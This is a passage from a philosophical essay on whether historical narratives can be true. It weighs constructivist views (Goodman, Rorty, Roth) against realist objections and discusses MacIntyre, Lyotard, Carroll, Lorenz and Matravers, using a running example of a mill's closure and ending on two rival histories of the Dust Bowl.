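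The *Rashomon* argument is weak. The Chronicler's job was to record everything true, not everything that anyone says. Where the husband and the robber contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. People can also divide up the same happenings differently. One historian may count a three-day strike as one event while another counts three days of striking, but these descriptions don't contradict each other any more than Putnam's two counts do. Roth needs descriptions that are both true and incompatible. He is right, though, that the Chronicler must use some concepts, and that these concepts don't come from the world.

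Roth's more interesting argument is about human action and comes from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied how people invent new ways of classifying one another. In the nineteenth century, statisticians began to count suicides, and suicide became a medical matter, a sign of insanity. Roth thinks that this new description "literally changes what someone previously did". Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he holds that people act intentionally only under a description, and he takes an intention to be a way a community describes behaviour, not a private event in someone's head. If that is all an intention is, new descriptions produce new actions, even in the past.

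Cato the Younger killed himself in 46 BC rather than live under Caesar. If calling this a suicide in the medical sense implies that he was mentally ill, then either he was ill in 46 BC or the description is false, and nineteenth-century doctors could not change which. A realist has more trouble with descriptions that concern only what someone meant to do. If nobody in Rome had quite the idea of an act of political protest, it may well be unsettled whether Cato meant to commit one. Hacking thought it may not have been "very determinate" whether later descriptions apply to earlier actions. He went further and wrote that when we redescribe an action, "in a certain logical sense what was done itself is modified". But if a later description settles something that was unsettled in 46 BC, it fills a gap in one past rather than giving us several pasts.

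Roth's last step brings in narrative. Unlike chemists, who have the periodic table, historians have no standard way to turn facts into events. As Danto pointed out, historians can describe many of these events, such as the beginning of the Black Death, only with hindsight. Roth argues that only an account running from the earlier time to the later one can identify such an event, and that the same account explains it. So as something to be explained, the event exists only under the narrative's description. Other narratives identify other events with other causes, and since these narratives can't be combined into one, there is no single fixed past.

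His best illustration is Fernand Braudel's history of the Mediterranean in the sixteenth century. Braudel described a "global Mediterranean" that reached as far as the Azores, the Baltic and the bend of the Niger. He would have been wrong to draw the region so widely if no ships or caravans had connected those places with the sea, even though the region can seem like his own creation because no map of the time showed it and no ruler governed it.

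### The minimal realist reply

Swaim and Currie agree that events may not come ready packaged, and that historians need imagination and a point of view to find connections in the past, but they think little depends on this. Their realism is the view that events exist in some sense independently of minds, that events have a structure in relation to one another, and that some narratives capture that structure better than others.

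Swaim and Currie's main example is the barter economy. Economists have long told a story in which people first swapped goods directly, found this awkward and invented money. Swaim and Currie point out that historians keep having to revise this story because of texts, archaeological finds and studies of living societies, to the point of asking whether barter economies ever existed. If barter economies existed only under the narrative's description, it would be hard to explain how a well-established narrative about them could turn out to be wrong.

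Roth would answer that what counts as evidence also depends on theories. But he agrees that nobody can tell without looking whether any traces support a given account of the past. The realist will say that looking helps only because the traces are there whatever the account. I think this leaves Roth with the harder task, although Swaim and Currie don't claim to have refuted him. They trace the dispute to a disagreement about philosophical method, namely whether an inquiry into knowledge has to begin with language. Currie expresses their side of it when he jokes that Danto made "metaphysical mountains out of semantic molehills".

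### Things older than any description

The American philosopher Paul Boghossian collected the main objections to views like Goodman's in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). The first concerns things that existed before anybody was there to describe them. The Philosophy Now review *Fear Of Knowledge by Paul Boghossian* gives the example of dinosaurs. If all facts depend on what societies do, there can be no facts about dinosaurs, because they lived before there were any societies. Some writers have accepted such conclusions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions Boghossian's example of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who denied that anybody could have died of tuberculosis before Robert Koch discovered the bacillus in 1882.

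McGinn adds in *Against World-Making* that humans evolved from earlier animals. Goodman did not suppose that dinosaurs made the world by describing it, so it is unclear what sort of world our ancestors evolved in.

Goodman answered in *Partisan Review* that a version can make stars older than itself because it "puts the stars much earlier than itself in its own space-time". On this view, making the stars is not an event that took place billions of years ago or when somebody invented astronomy. Roth similarly replies that what we make need not share the features of the making, just as someone can make a black-and-white picture of a coloured object.

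These replies remove the contradiction, but if making a star doesn't bring it into existence at any time, "make" no longer has its usual meaning, and it is hard to see what the claim could mean except that we made the concept. Roth's comparison also works against him, because a picture of a coloured object requires an object that was there to be pictured. So the objection succeeds against the view that descriptions bring things into existence, but not against the more modest view that nobody can describe a star without the concept of one.

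### Concepts of independent things

Boghossian next objects that some concepts are concepts of things we did not make. Part of what physicists mean by "electron" is that electrons existed before us and that we consist partly of them. On this view, someone who says that humans constructed electrons has misunderstood the word.

Rorty replied that he agreed. It is useful to talk about mountains, he wrote, and one of the obvious truths about mountains is that they were here before anybody talked about them. Anyone who doubts this probably can't use the word properly. But he rejected the further question of whether reality as it is in itself, apart from the ways people find it useful to describe it, contains mountains.

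The objection therefore applies to Goodman's way of speaking but not to Rorty. But Rorty now seems to accept everything a realist about the past needs. The concept of a past event works like the concept of a mountain, since the pay rise of 1990 happened before anyone told a story about why the mill failed. If Rorty is willing to say that it happened, and that it would have happened without the story, he rejects the constitution claim about the mill. He would only refuse to add that this is so "in itself", and most realists could do without that addition.

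### Contradictory constructions

Boghossian's book opens with a dispute over the origin of the first Americans. Archaeologists say they came from Asia, while some Native American groups say their ancestors emerged from inside the earth. If societies construct facts, one society could construct the fact that the first Americans came from Asia, and another the fact that they did not. Both facts would then hold, which is impossible.

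A constructivist can point out that each construction may be possible without both being possible together, just as either of two candidates may win an election although they can't both win. But if the two societies really exist and have each done whatever it takes to construct a fact, something has to prevent one of them from succeeding. The facts about the first Americans can't prevent it, since on this theory there aren't any yet.

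Goodman's reply is that the constructions hold in different worlds. Declos (2019), in *Goodman's Many Worlds*, defends him against the charge that the idea of several worlds is contradictory. Historians speak of "the medieval world" without implying that nothing else exists, and a Goodmanian world can similarly be whatever a right version is about. But if the archaeologists and their opponents are describing different worlds, they do not disagree, although they think they do. Goodman would also deny that both versions are right merely because two societies accept them, and Rorty would say that he has to judge the question in the vocabulary he has. Either way, one version is rejected. The objection therefore defeats the view that a society constructs a fact simply by accepting a story. It also requires Goodman to explain rightness without appealing to the facts, which is the weakest part of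 his account.

### Is the claim itself only a story?

The oldest objection applies the constitution claim, that there are no truths apart from narratives, to itself. If the claim is true whatever story anyone tells, it is a counterexample to itself. If it is true only in some stories, the realist can tell one in which it is false. John Searle, reviewing Boghossian's book in The New York Review of Books, reports that Boghossian takes this argument seriously but does not regard it as decisive, partly because relativists tend to see it as a logical trick.

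In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche imagined readers objecting that his own view of nature was only an interpretation, and answered, "so much the better". According to Declos, Goodman thought that irrealism might itself be a version. Rorty said that dropping the idea of truth as something out there does not mean discovering that there is no truth out there. He tried to make his own vocabulary look attractive rather than prove the old one wrong. Roth says openly that his case depends on Thomas Kuhn's history of science, so it rests partly on a narrative.

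None of these positions contradicts itself, but they leave their defenders with less to say to a realist, who can reply that she has looked at the new vocabulary and doesn't find it attractive. Roth is in the best position, because he can argue that Kuhn's history is better supported than its rivals. But then it matters whether Kuhn was right about what scientists did, and the realist can ask what he was right about.

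### According to a story, according to a story

Boghossian's last objection is to the idea that every truth is relative. He reads Rorty as replacing "There were dinosaurs" with something like "According to a theory that we accept, there were dinosaurs". In the mill example, "The mill closed" would become "According to Story B, the mill closed". If it is simply a fact that the mill closes in Story B, then at least one fact needs no story, and it would be strange if facts about stories could hold outright but facts about mills could not. If it isn't, the statement has to become "According to some story, according to Story B, the mill closed", which needs another prefix in turn, and so on without end, so nobody could ever finish saying what they meant.

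Goodman escapes this regress, since he used much the same argument against adding "according to the geocentric system" to a statement. For him, true versions are simply true, each in its own world. Roth can escape it too, because a statement may depend on concepts without being about them. For example, "The mill closed" requires the English language but does not mean "According to English, the mill closed". The regress does defeat the popular form of the constitution claim, that Story A is true for some people, Story B is true for others, and there is nothing more to say.

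But Roth's view faces a similar difficulty. Suppose somebody first told Story B in a pub in 1995. Telling a story is an event. If events exist only under a narrative's description, that event did not exist until a second narrative described it, and the telling of the second narrative needs a third. Roth could reply that descriptions support one another like the parts of a web, so none has to come first. But nobody has yet described the telling of the newest story in the web, so on this theory nobody has told it.

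The natural response is to exempt some events from the constitution claim. As Swaim and Currie read him, Roth may already do so by leaving room for a chronology of facts that do not depend on minds. The telling in the pub would go into that chronology, along with the pay rise, the dividend, the end of the quotas and the closure. The claim would then cover only larger things, such as the decline of the mill. A realist can treat the decline as one of the fifteen sums of the chronicle's four events. Historians can disagree about whether to count it as a further event and still agree about everything that happened at the mill.

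## Narrative as the source of standards of evidence: MacIntyre and Lyotard

Even if Roth leaves some events to a chronology that does not depend on narratives, somebody still has to decide which reports belong in it. People who believe different stories about the closure may also disagree about how to test the disputed memo. Some would check it against the office files, and others would object that the owners had years to tamper with those. In the late 1970s, the Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) and the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998) both argued that standards for judging evidence depend on narratives. They disagreed about whether people can still have good reasons for moving from one standard to another.

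### Hamlet's problem

MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* starts with people who find that they have badly misjudged others. A man believes his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him. He still has the evidence for his belief, such as any praise from his boss, but it now fits another reading just as well. So he loses his belief about his boss and some confidence in his judgement of people. MacIntyre called this an epistemological crisis.

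Hamlet's crisis is deeper. He comes home from Wittenberg to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle, and MacIntyre thought Hamlet had too many ways to make sense of this. It could be a revenge story like those in the Norse sagas, or a contest for power of the kind Machiavelli described. Each would give him a different idea of which possible witnesses to believe, including a ghost. To choose between the stories, he must already know what to count as evidence, but that depends on which story he chooses.

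This circle is the strong form of the reliability claim, but Hamlet partly escapes it. He has actors perform a murder like the one the ghost described and watches his uncle, who breaks off the performance. The experiment relies on the idea that guilty people tend to give themselves away, which Hamlet could accept whichever story he was in, so he does not already have to trust the ghost.

MacIntyre thought people recover from such a crisis by constructing a new narrative, which must explain both how they could "intelligibly have held" their old beliefs and why those beliefs were wrong. The fired man might learn that his boss had decided months earlier to let him go and was kind to him out of guilt. This explains both the praise and the dismissal, and gives him a better idea of what praise can mean. Without this narrative, he would have no reason to trust his new opinion of his boss more than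 his old one.

Someone who has replaced a failed account with a new one cannot be sure that the new one will not fail too. *More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the most we can claim for an account is that it is the best so far, and that our idea of what makes an account the best will itself change. MacIntyre wrote, "Philosophers have customarily been Emmas and not Hamlets." Jane Austen's Emma finds that she has misread her friend Harriet's position, adopts Mr Knightley's view instead and, unlike Hamlet, never suspects that this view might fail too.

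### Galileo and the falling stone

MacIntyre then applied the argument to science, in response to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists work within paradigms, shared frameworks that include standards for judging solutions. He compared a change of paradigm to a conversion, and many readers concluded that scientists have no good reasons for such changes. MacIntyre agreed that observation depends on theory but rejected this conclusion.

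MacIntyre's main example was Galileo. Late medieval astronomers could predict the positions of the planets fairly well with Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles, but the system did not fit Aristotle's physics. Some treated it as a device for calculation that was not supposed to be true. MacIntyre took this as a sign of crisis, since they had given up connecting how the heavens seemed with how they were. On his account, Galileo rejected this attitude, reconciled astronomy with mechanics and gave experiment a new role. Galileo also changed what it meant to appeal to the facts, so he did more than confront Aristotle with them. Scientists could then look back and work out which of the old theories' anomalies had been real counterexamples.

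Galileo's discussion of falling stones illustrates this. People who denied that the earth moves pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at the foot of the tower. They thought that if the earth were turning, the tower would move during the fall and leave the stone behind. Galileo replied that the stone shares the earth's motion, just as a stone dropped from the mast of a steadily moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. Both sides expected the stone to land at the foot of the tower, but Galileo's theory also explained why this had seemed to prove that the earth was at rest.

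It is less clear that this explanation is a narrative, since it is a piece of mechanics with no beginning, middle or end. Similarly, Einstein's theory explains why Newton's worked so well, because its equations give almost the same results at speeds far below that of light, and physicists can show this without telling a story. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, explains that MacIntyre used "narrative" for any interpretive account of human experience, including theories in physics. In that broad sense, it is hardly surprising that standards of evidence come from narratives.

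MacIntyre also made the more substantial claim that science is rational only if people can write its history truthfully and rationally. Someone comparing Galileo's theory with Aristotle's needs to know how the supporters of each dealt with its problems over time. But scientists seldom need this history to judge a single measurement, so narrative matters most when people disagree about the standards themselves.

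### How one tradition defeats another

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) MacIntyre extended the argument to whole traditions of moral and intellectual enquiry, such as those that began with Aristotle and Augustine. Each has its own texts, unsolved problems and standards of argument, and he thought that nobody can judge between them from a neutral position, so there are "rationalities rather than rationality". Corfield describes MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the Irish and the English communities. The Irish name Doire Colmcille refers to St Columba's oak grove, a place with a continuous identity since 546. The English name Londonderry refers to a seventeenth-century settlement, and using it presupposes that the settlement is legitimate. The English thought they had acquired land that belonged to nobody, while the Irish thought the English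 had seized land that nobody could own.

One tradition can still defeat another, as Grant, in *Thomist or Relativist?*, explains. A tradition is in crisis when its members can see by their own standards that it has a problem and repeatedly fail to solve it. They may then learn a rival tradition well enough to see their own from its point of view. MacIntyre thought they would be justified in changing sides under these conditions:

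- The rival explains why their tradition was bound to run into the problem.
- It solves the problem, or does without the assumption that caused it.
- It is not in a crisis of its own.

No neutral standard is necessary, because the old standards show that something has gone wrong and the new ones explain what.

Suppose believers in Story A trust company accounts, and the accounts of rival mills show that several paid higher wages, bought new looms and survived the end of the quotas. Story A then has a problem by its believers' own standards, and Story B can solve it. Story B might also explain why people blamed the wages, if the local paper reported the pay rise while the dividend appeared only in the accounts. This would give believers in Story A a good reason to change their minds, which they would not have if the other side merely told them that they had always been on the owners' side.

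### A realist about truth

MacIntyre sometimes sounds as if he accepted the constitution claim. He wrote, "Facts, like telescopes and wigs for gentlemen, were a seventeenth-century invention" (quoted in The New Atlantis). According to Lutz, he denied that the fact that John has red hair exists apart from the truth of the sentence "John has red hair". But like White, he used "fact" to mean something with the form of a sentence. He rejected Russell's theory but still thought the colour of John's hair determines whether the sentence is true.

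MacIntyre took from Thomas Aquinas the idea that truth is the adequacy of the mind to its objects. He wrote that a false belief is a failure of the mind "and not of its objects". This makes him a correspondence theorist in a broad sense. Grant reports that the philosopher John Haldane doubted this, because MacIntyre also wrote that the mind is adequate to its objects when its expectations are "not liable to disappointment". That remark resembles William James's view of truth. Grant suggests that it describes how to recognise truth rather than defining it, which fits MacIntyre's later writing better.

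MacIntyre's theory of crises needs a realist idea of truth. The fired man wants to say that he had good reasons for his old belief and that it was false all along. If truth were whatever his standards supported, the belief would have been true until he changed them. MacIntyre therefore accepted the reliability claim, including much of its strong form, and rejected the constitution claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* says that for him the world is the only measure of whether a theory is true.

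This also means the tradition that wins an argument may be the worse one. After church authorities in Paris and Oxford condemned several Aristotelian teachings in 1277, the followers of Duns Scotus and William of Ockham came to dominate Catholic thought, and its leading thinkers saw this as progress. MacIntyre considered it a decline, which he could not have done if the winners' standards determined what was true.

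### Lyotard and the grand narratives

Lyotard wrote *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) as a report on knowledge for the government of Quebec, and later called it the worst of his books. Its main question is what entitles people to claim knowledge, which he called the problem of legitimation.

Lyotard compared scientists with traditional storytellers. Among the Cashinahua, who live in the western Amazon, a narrator begins by saying that he will tell the story as he has always heard it. This is all the authority he needs, and nobody asks for proof. Scientists must offer evidence and answer their critics, and by their standards the storyteller knows nothing. But they cannot show by experiment that experiments are the right way to settle questions without already assuming it. Lyotard concluded that science had relied for its authority on narrative, the kind of knowledge that scientists dismissed.

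Lyotard called these stories grand narratives, or "metanarratives" in the English translation. Shalizi, reviewing *The Postmodern Condition*, points out that they are stories about scientific knowledge that legitimate it, not narratives about narratives. In one, from the Enlightenment, the "hero of knowledge" works towards universal peace. The other, from German philosophy around the founding of the University of Berlin in 1810, presents the sciences as parts of a single system in which mind comes to understand itself.

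Lyotard thought the German and Enlightenment stories had both undermined themselves. The German story required all knowledge to prove its place in the system but could not meet this requirement itself. The Enlightenment story moved from true statements to just policies, but "The door is closed" does not imply that anyone ought to open it. He defined "postmodern" as "incredulity toward metanarratives" and added that scientific progress had both produced this disbelief and depended on it. He feared that efficiency would replace the old stories, so that research would count only if it improved the performance of some system. He proposed instead to value dissent and new moves that change the rules of a discipline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* reads *The Postmodern Condition* as both describing the loss of metanarratives and recommending that we give them up.

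Lyotard's argument is stronger on why a society should honour and pay for science than on whether scientific results are reliable. The grand narratives addressed the first question. If the reliability of results had also depended on them, people who stopped believing the narratives should have begun to doubt results such as the melting point of copper, and hardly anyone did. An expert can date the ink on the 1991 memo without having a view on the emancipation of humanity.

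Lyotard was right that scientists can't prove their basic standards without assuming them. But the same is true of every basic standard, including the Cashinahua narrator's, so a story can't provide the missing proof. It also doesn't follow that all standards are equally good.

MacIntyre's narratives are much smaller than Lyotard's grand narratives. Someone who no longer believes that history is progress toward freedom can still accept his account of how Galileo's theory improved on Aristotle's, which covers one subject and does not require history to have a goal. MacIntyre also thought that such accounts could be true, and that some are better than others for reasons their opponents could come to accept. He criticised Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* for treating past systems of thought as if none had a better claim to truth than the others, while proposing a system of its own. Lyotard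 faces a similar question, since his account of the rise and fall of the grand narratives is itself a long story about the modern West, though he did warn readers that his definition of the postmodern simplified "to the extreme".

### Is this relativism about evidence?

MacIntyre argued, against relativism, that people can have good reason to prefer one tradition to another even if each judges by its own standards, because history shows that traditions sometimes fail by their own standards. *Beyond Relativism* compares him with Rorty. MacIntyre thinks progress between traditions means removing incoherence and getting closer to truth, whereas Rorty offers no standard of progress that applies across vocabularies. But a tradition can remove its incoherence and still be wrong, so MacIntyre's test provides evidence of progress towards truth but does not guarantee it.

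Seipel (2015), in *In defense of the rationality of traditions*, rejects a more awkward objection, that MacIntyre's theory either contradicts his own view of rationality or depends on the standards of his tradition. If he can justify it to people of any tradition, there are neutral standards after all. If he can justify it only to Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, others have no reason to accept it. MacIntyre more or less chose the second option, claiming that Thomism is rationally justified by Thomist standards. This is consistent, because a claim can be true everywhere even if only some people can justify it, but it gives outsiders little reason to agree with him.

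He may have conceded too much. Grant notes that MacIntyre accepted some universal standards, such as the rule against contradicting oneself, but thought these too thin to settle moral disputes. Standards of observation are widely shared too. Boghossian pointed out that Cardinal Bellarmine, who opposed Galileo on scriptural grounds, trusted his eyes in daily life as Galileo did. MacIntyre's Irish example also concerns justice more than evidence. The two communities disagreed about who was entitled to the land but could agree that English settlers had built a town there.

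When no tradition is in crisis, the disagreement continues. MacIntyre accepted this, and thought that decisive failures were rare and that whole nations could hold on for long periods to doctrines their opponents found irrational. A realist can accept it too, because if two traditions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if no one can show which. But the test favours people who never admit to a problem. If believers in Story A dismiss every awkward document as a forgery, they will never reach a crisis. MacIntyre's answer was that enquiry requires virtues, such as a willingness to accept criticism. This is a good answer, but it judges the stubborn believers by a standard they need not have accepted, so he seems to need standards that apply to every tradition.

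Sometimes both sides of a dispute claim to have won. MacIntyre argued that liberalism had failed by its own standards, because liberals set out to find principles that any rational person would accept and are still arguing about them. A liberal can reply that continuing argument among free people is a success. Each side can then write a history in which the other lost, but if a side wins only when the losers can recognise their own failure, neither has won yet.

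The same could happen at the mill. Believers in Story A might say that grief over lost jobs led the others to trust the memo, and believers in Story B might say that loyalty to the owners led the others to doubt it. Neither explanation shows whether the memo is genuine. Suppose an expert then found that the manufacturer first used the paper's watermark in 1996. Believers in Story B would accept such a finding about any other document, so they would have no good reason to reject it here.

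## Can a story made only of true statements be false?

If an expert shows that the 1991 memo is a forgery, believers in Story B can no longer cite it, but they can still tell their story using only true sentences. They can begin with the dividend, leave out the pay rise and end with the closure. Believers in Story A can do the same by beginning with the pay rise and leaving out the dividend. Yet each group thinks the other is wrong about why the mill closed.

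This is the first question on which the two sides disagree. If a story made only of true statements can be false, it has content beyond those statements that the facts can refute, and the whole-story claim fails at least in part. If it can't, White, Mink and Ankersmit were right that the central message of a history can't be tested against the facts as its sentences can.

Outside history, people often mislead one another with true statements. In an old joke, a ship's captain writes in the log, "The mate was drunk today." The next day the mate writes, "The captain was sober today." Both entries are true, but readers of the mate's will conclude that the captain is usually drunk. Philosophers of language distinguish the literal meaning of a sentence from what a speaker conveys by choosing to say it, so a strict defender of the whole-story claim could call the mate's entry misleading but not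 false. Still, the belief it produces is false, and the ship's owners could find that out. Whether we call a history like this "false" or "misleading" matters less than whether it conveys beliefs that the facts can contradict.

The mate could cancel the suggestion by adding "as he always is". Similarly, a historian could write that the owners drew a dividend and that the mill closed, and add that she doesn't mean to connect the two. But if she did this for every pair of events, she would end up with a chronicle.

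### Carroll on selecting and inventing

In *Interpretation, History, and Narrative* (first published in 1990), the philosopher Noël Carroll (2001) argued against White's reasons for thinking that a historian's plot is a fiction. He accepted that historians select and arrange, but denied that this makes their narratives fictional.

People make narratives, just as they make maps, and in that sense narratives are inventions. It doesn't follow that people have made up what the narratives represent. A map of Lyon may omit every tree and still have the streets in the right places. Similarly, a historian who writes a history of a mill and leaves out its canteen has not added anything false.

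Carroll also rejected White's standard for judging narratives. White seems to have assumed that a narrative is fictional to the extent that it fails to reproduce the past, but a representation can be accurate without being a copy. The philosopher Andrew Norman made a similar point in 1991. He argued that calling a history distorted merely because it is incomplete means comparing it with a complete history that has no point of view, and he thought the idea of such a history was incoherent.

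According to Carroll, narratives can get the course of events right, including background conditions, causes and effects, and people's reasoning about what to do. E. M. Forster's example of a plot is "The king died and then the queen died of grief". The words "of grief" give the cause of the queen's death, so if she died of typhoid, the plot is wrong even though both deaths happened in that order. In another essay, Carroll proposed that the earlier events in a narrative are usually necessary conditions for the later ones, or contribute to such conditions. Historians can investigate whether particular events played that role.

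To deal with omissions, Carroll added another standard, comprehensiveness, which requires a history to include the events that earlier research has shown to be relevant to its subject. A history of the outbreak of the American Revolution that omitted the debates over taxation would be inadequate, however accurate its sentences were. Comprehensiveness does not correspond to anything in the past, but Carroll thought experience shows that such standards are reliable guides to the truth.

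Carroll's argument about causes is the strongest of these, because he identifies something in a plot that can be false. The standard of comprehensiveness is harder to apply, because which events are relevant depends on the subject, and White argued that historians choose their subjects. Carroll can reply that once a historian has chosen to write about the causes of the Revolution, the historian no longer decides whether taxation is relevant.

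### Positivism turned round

Chris Lorenz's *Can Histories Be True?* (1998) makes a broader criticism that includes Carroll's complaint that White expected narratives to be copies. The positivists of the early twentieth century thought that a statement had factual content only if observation could confirm it, and that explaining an event meant bringing it under a general law. They regarded everything else in a history, including its plot and images, as decoration. Lorenz argues that White and Ankersmit made this decoration the most important part of a history but still agreed with the positivists that it has no factual content.

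In *Explorations between philosophy and history* (2014), Lorenz discusses Ankersmit's distinction between statements such as "Stalin died in Moscow on 5 March 1953", which are true on their own, and terms such as "the Enlightenment", which only offer a point of view on the past. Lorenz replies that philosophers of science gave up this contrast decades ago, after W. V. Quine, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn argued that even simple observations depend on theories. "The mill closed in 1994" depends on assumptions about what counts as closing and whether the company's records are reliable. "The owners ran the mill down" depends on many more assumptions, but Lorenz thinks the difference is one of degree. If a single statement can be true even though it depends on assumptions, so can a whole narrative.

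Lorenz makes a similar point about explanation. Ankersmit rejected the positivists' view that historians explain events with laws, but he kept their view that causal explanation requires laws. He therefore opposed narrative understanding to causal understanding and left causes out of narrative understanding. Lorenz also argues that a theory on which histories have no truth value doesn't fit what historians do. They use evidence from research to criticise one another's narratives, and they would have no reason to do so if research had no bearing on those narratives.

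But tracing the distinction to the positivists doesn't refute it, since Ankersmit could admit that he took it from them and argue that they were right. Lorenz therefore needs his argument about theories, and that argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who notices how many assumptions go into "The mill closed in 1994" may decide, as Roth does, that even events depend on our descriptions.

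Zícari (2015), in *Narrativa literaria e historia, algunos puntos de debate*, defends White against Lorenz. He objects that Lorenz conflates White with Ankersmit, and denies that White separated facts from plots as the positivists separated facts from interpretations. In White's theory, the plot gives the facts their place. Zícari adds that nobody disputes that Salvador Allende lost power in Chile in 1973, but historians argue about how to connect such facts. His example is the end of the long post-war boom, which some people blame on the sudden rise in oil prices and others on workers' high wages cutting into profits.

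This example seems to support Lorenz more than White. If profits had held up until oil prices rose, the story about wages would be hard to defend, and economists can check whether they did. Zícari thinks the choice between such interpretations ultimately depends on moral, political and aesthetic attitudes. But he also accepts most of what a realist wants to establish, because he agrees that evidence can refute interpretations of history, as it can in the natural sciences.

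A reply to Lorenz, *On the 'strudel and apples' theory of historiography*, criticizes him from the other direction. It denies that history contains separate facts for historians to select and assemble into a narrative. On this view, historians use evidence to infer descriptions of the past, including descriptions of causes, and writing the narrative is only the last stage. If that is right, the four dated lines about the mill are also conclusions, drawn from payrolls, accounts and trade regulations. Claims about causes are the same kind of conclusion, but they require longer and riskier inferences.

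Some philosophers prefer to say that interpretations are justified rather than true. Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen takes this view in IAI's *History is never true, but it can be justified*, arguing that historians' most important contributions to knowledge are interpretations that bring many facts together. One of his examples is "the Thaw", the name for the Soviet period from the mid-1950s to the early 1960s. The word is a metaphor, but it implies that repression eased. If historians had found that arrests and censorship increased in those years, they would have had to give up the name, and it seems they could reasonably have called it false.

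### Matravers's partial defence of White

Matravers (2022), in *Non-Fictions and Narrative Truths*, thinks that Carroll and Norman refuted White's boldest claim, that writing history is a way of making fiction, but overlooked a more modest one. The more modest claim is that historians and novelists use the same techniques, and that these affect what readers believe. Since we know most distant events only through representations, the form of those representations matters.

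Matravers first makes several concessions to the realist. A black-and-white photograph of a wedding does not represent the wedding as black and white, and likewise a narrative does not always attribute its own features to the events it describes. When a historian does attribute something to the events, other people can usually check it. For example, a history of Waterloo might say that the British infantry formed squares because the French cavalry was attacking, which is either true or false.

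Another of his examples contains an error. He writes that the battle precipitated the Congress of Vienna, and that a historian who denied this would be in a factual dispute with historians who asserted it. The dispute would be factual, but the historian who denied the claim would be right, because the congress opened in 1814 and its members signed the Final Act nine days before the battle. The error supports the realist, because it shows that a claimed connection between two real events can be false, and that dates alone are sometimes enough to refute it.

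Matravers thinks White's best case rests on selection. Any narrative of Waterloo leaves out nearly everything that happened there, such as a French officer's visit to the privy. His more serious example is Richard Attenborough's film *Gandhi* (1982). The film shows Gandhi's non-violent protests in South Africa, the salt march and his attempts to stop violence between Hindus and Muslims, but omits Gandhi's contemptuous remarks about black Africans, such as those in a speech in Bombay in 1896. Critics could therefore call the film misleading even if every detail in it were accurate.

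Matravers doesn't accuse Attenborough of deceit, since every narrative needs a perspective. He compares the film to Red House, the home that William Morris and Philip Webb designed. When the National Trust took over the house in 2003, it had to choose between keeping later owners' decoration and restoring the rooms to their state in Morris's time. It chose restoration, but either choice would have been reasonable. Matravers concludes that two narratives of the same event can both be adequate and still give very different impressions of it, and he thinks Carroll has no way to rank them.

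Visitors to Red House may learn little about the later owners, but nothing in the rooms suggests that there were none. But someone who knows Gandhi only from the film may well believe that in South Africa he regarded black people as the equals of Indians, which his speeches of the 1890s contradict. Some omissions that leave people ignorant are unavoidable, but an omission is more serious when it leads people to believe something false. Whether a story's omissions do this is a better test for Carroll than whether the story is comprehensive.

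The test depends on the audience, because people draw different conclusions from the same omission. A historian of South Africa could watch *Gandhi* without being misled. So it may be more accurate to say that a narrative misleads a certain audience than that it is false in itself. That concedes something to White, but the facts still matter, because once we know what the audience will conclude, we can compare that conclusion with them.

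### Do people live stories?

White asked whether the world really presents itself to us as well-made stories, and expected the answer to be no. Several philosophers have replied that human actions, at least, have the form of stories before any historian describes them. If they are right, a historian's plot can correspond to the form the actions already had.

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that we understand actions, including our own, by finding their place in a story. In his words, "Stories are lived before they are told". He imagined waiting for a bus when a young man next to him suddenly says, "The name of the common wild duck is *Histrionicus histrionicus histrionicus*." The sentence is clear, but we can't tell what the man is doing. We could if we learned that he had mistaken MacIntyre for someone who asked him about ducks the day before, or that he was a spy giving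 a badly chosen password.

The American philosopher David Carr developed the idea in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986). We hear a note in a melody as following earlier notes and leading to later ones, and Carr thought we experience our actions similarly, as the middle of something with a beginning and an expected end. People keep trying to see their actions as a storyteller would, and communities do the same with their past. Historians continue this activity with more hindsight.

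Mink had argued the opposite. He thought life contains hopes and plans, but that "only in retrospective stories are hopes unfulfilled, plans miscarried, battles decisive". MacIntyre replied that people also look back on their own lives, and anticipate doing so when they act.

Van den Akker sides with Mink and begins with an episode from the *Odyssey*. While Odysseus is fighting his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus rushes to the storeroom for weapons and leaves the door open, so the suitors arm themselves too. Telemachus admits he is to blame. "He let the suitors arm themselves" is a true description of what he did, but he could not have understood his action that way at the time. Van den Akker argues that MacIntyre and Carr missed this. People can guess at the consequences of their actions, but only a narrator knows them, and plots depend on the difference between what the narrator knows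 and what the characters know.

Each side seems partly right. The mill workers of 1990 had hopes and expectations for the future, so a historian who writes that they thought they had won a lasting victory is making a factual claim, which their letters might confirm. The workers could not yet have described the rise in one of Danto's narrative sentences, but later events, not the people who tell the story, make such sentences true.

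The answer to White's question of whether people live stories does not settle whether histories can be false. If people do live stories, historians can get those stories wrong, and if they don't, a description written with hindsight still has to fit what happened later. Carr's view also doesn't give historians a way to choose a plot, because the owners and the workers presumably lived through the same years as different stories, and either group may have been wrong about its own.

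### Two histories of the Dust Bowl

In 1979 two historians, Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster, published books about the drought and dust storms that struck the southern Great Plains in the 1930s. The environmental historian William Cronon compared the books in *A Place for Stories* (1992), probably the best-known discussion of White's problem by a working historian. Bonnifield and Worster used many of the same documents and agreed on most of the facts, but they told nearly opposite stories.

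Bonnifield's history of the Dust Bowl is about brave people in a natural disaster. The rains failed, the farmers stayed and rebuilt their communities, and the whole country later benefited. He called the farmers "builders for tomorrow". Worster thought the farmers largely caused the disaster themselves. He argued that drought was normal on the plains, and that the storms followed because an economy that treated land as a source of profit had ploughed up the grass that held the soil. He saw the disaster as the result of American culture working exactly as it was meant to.

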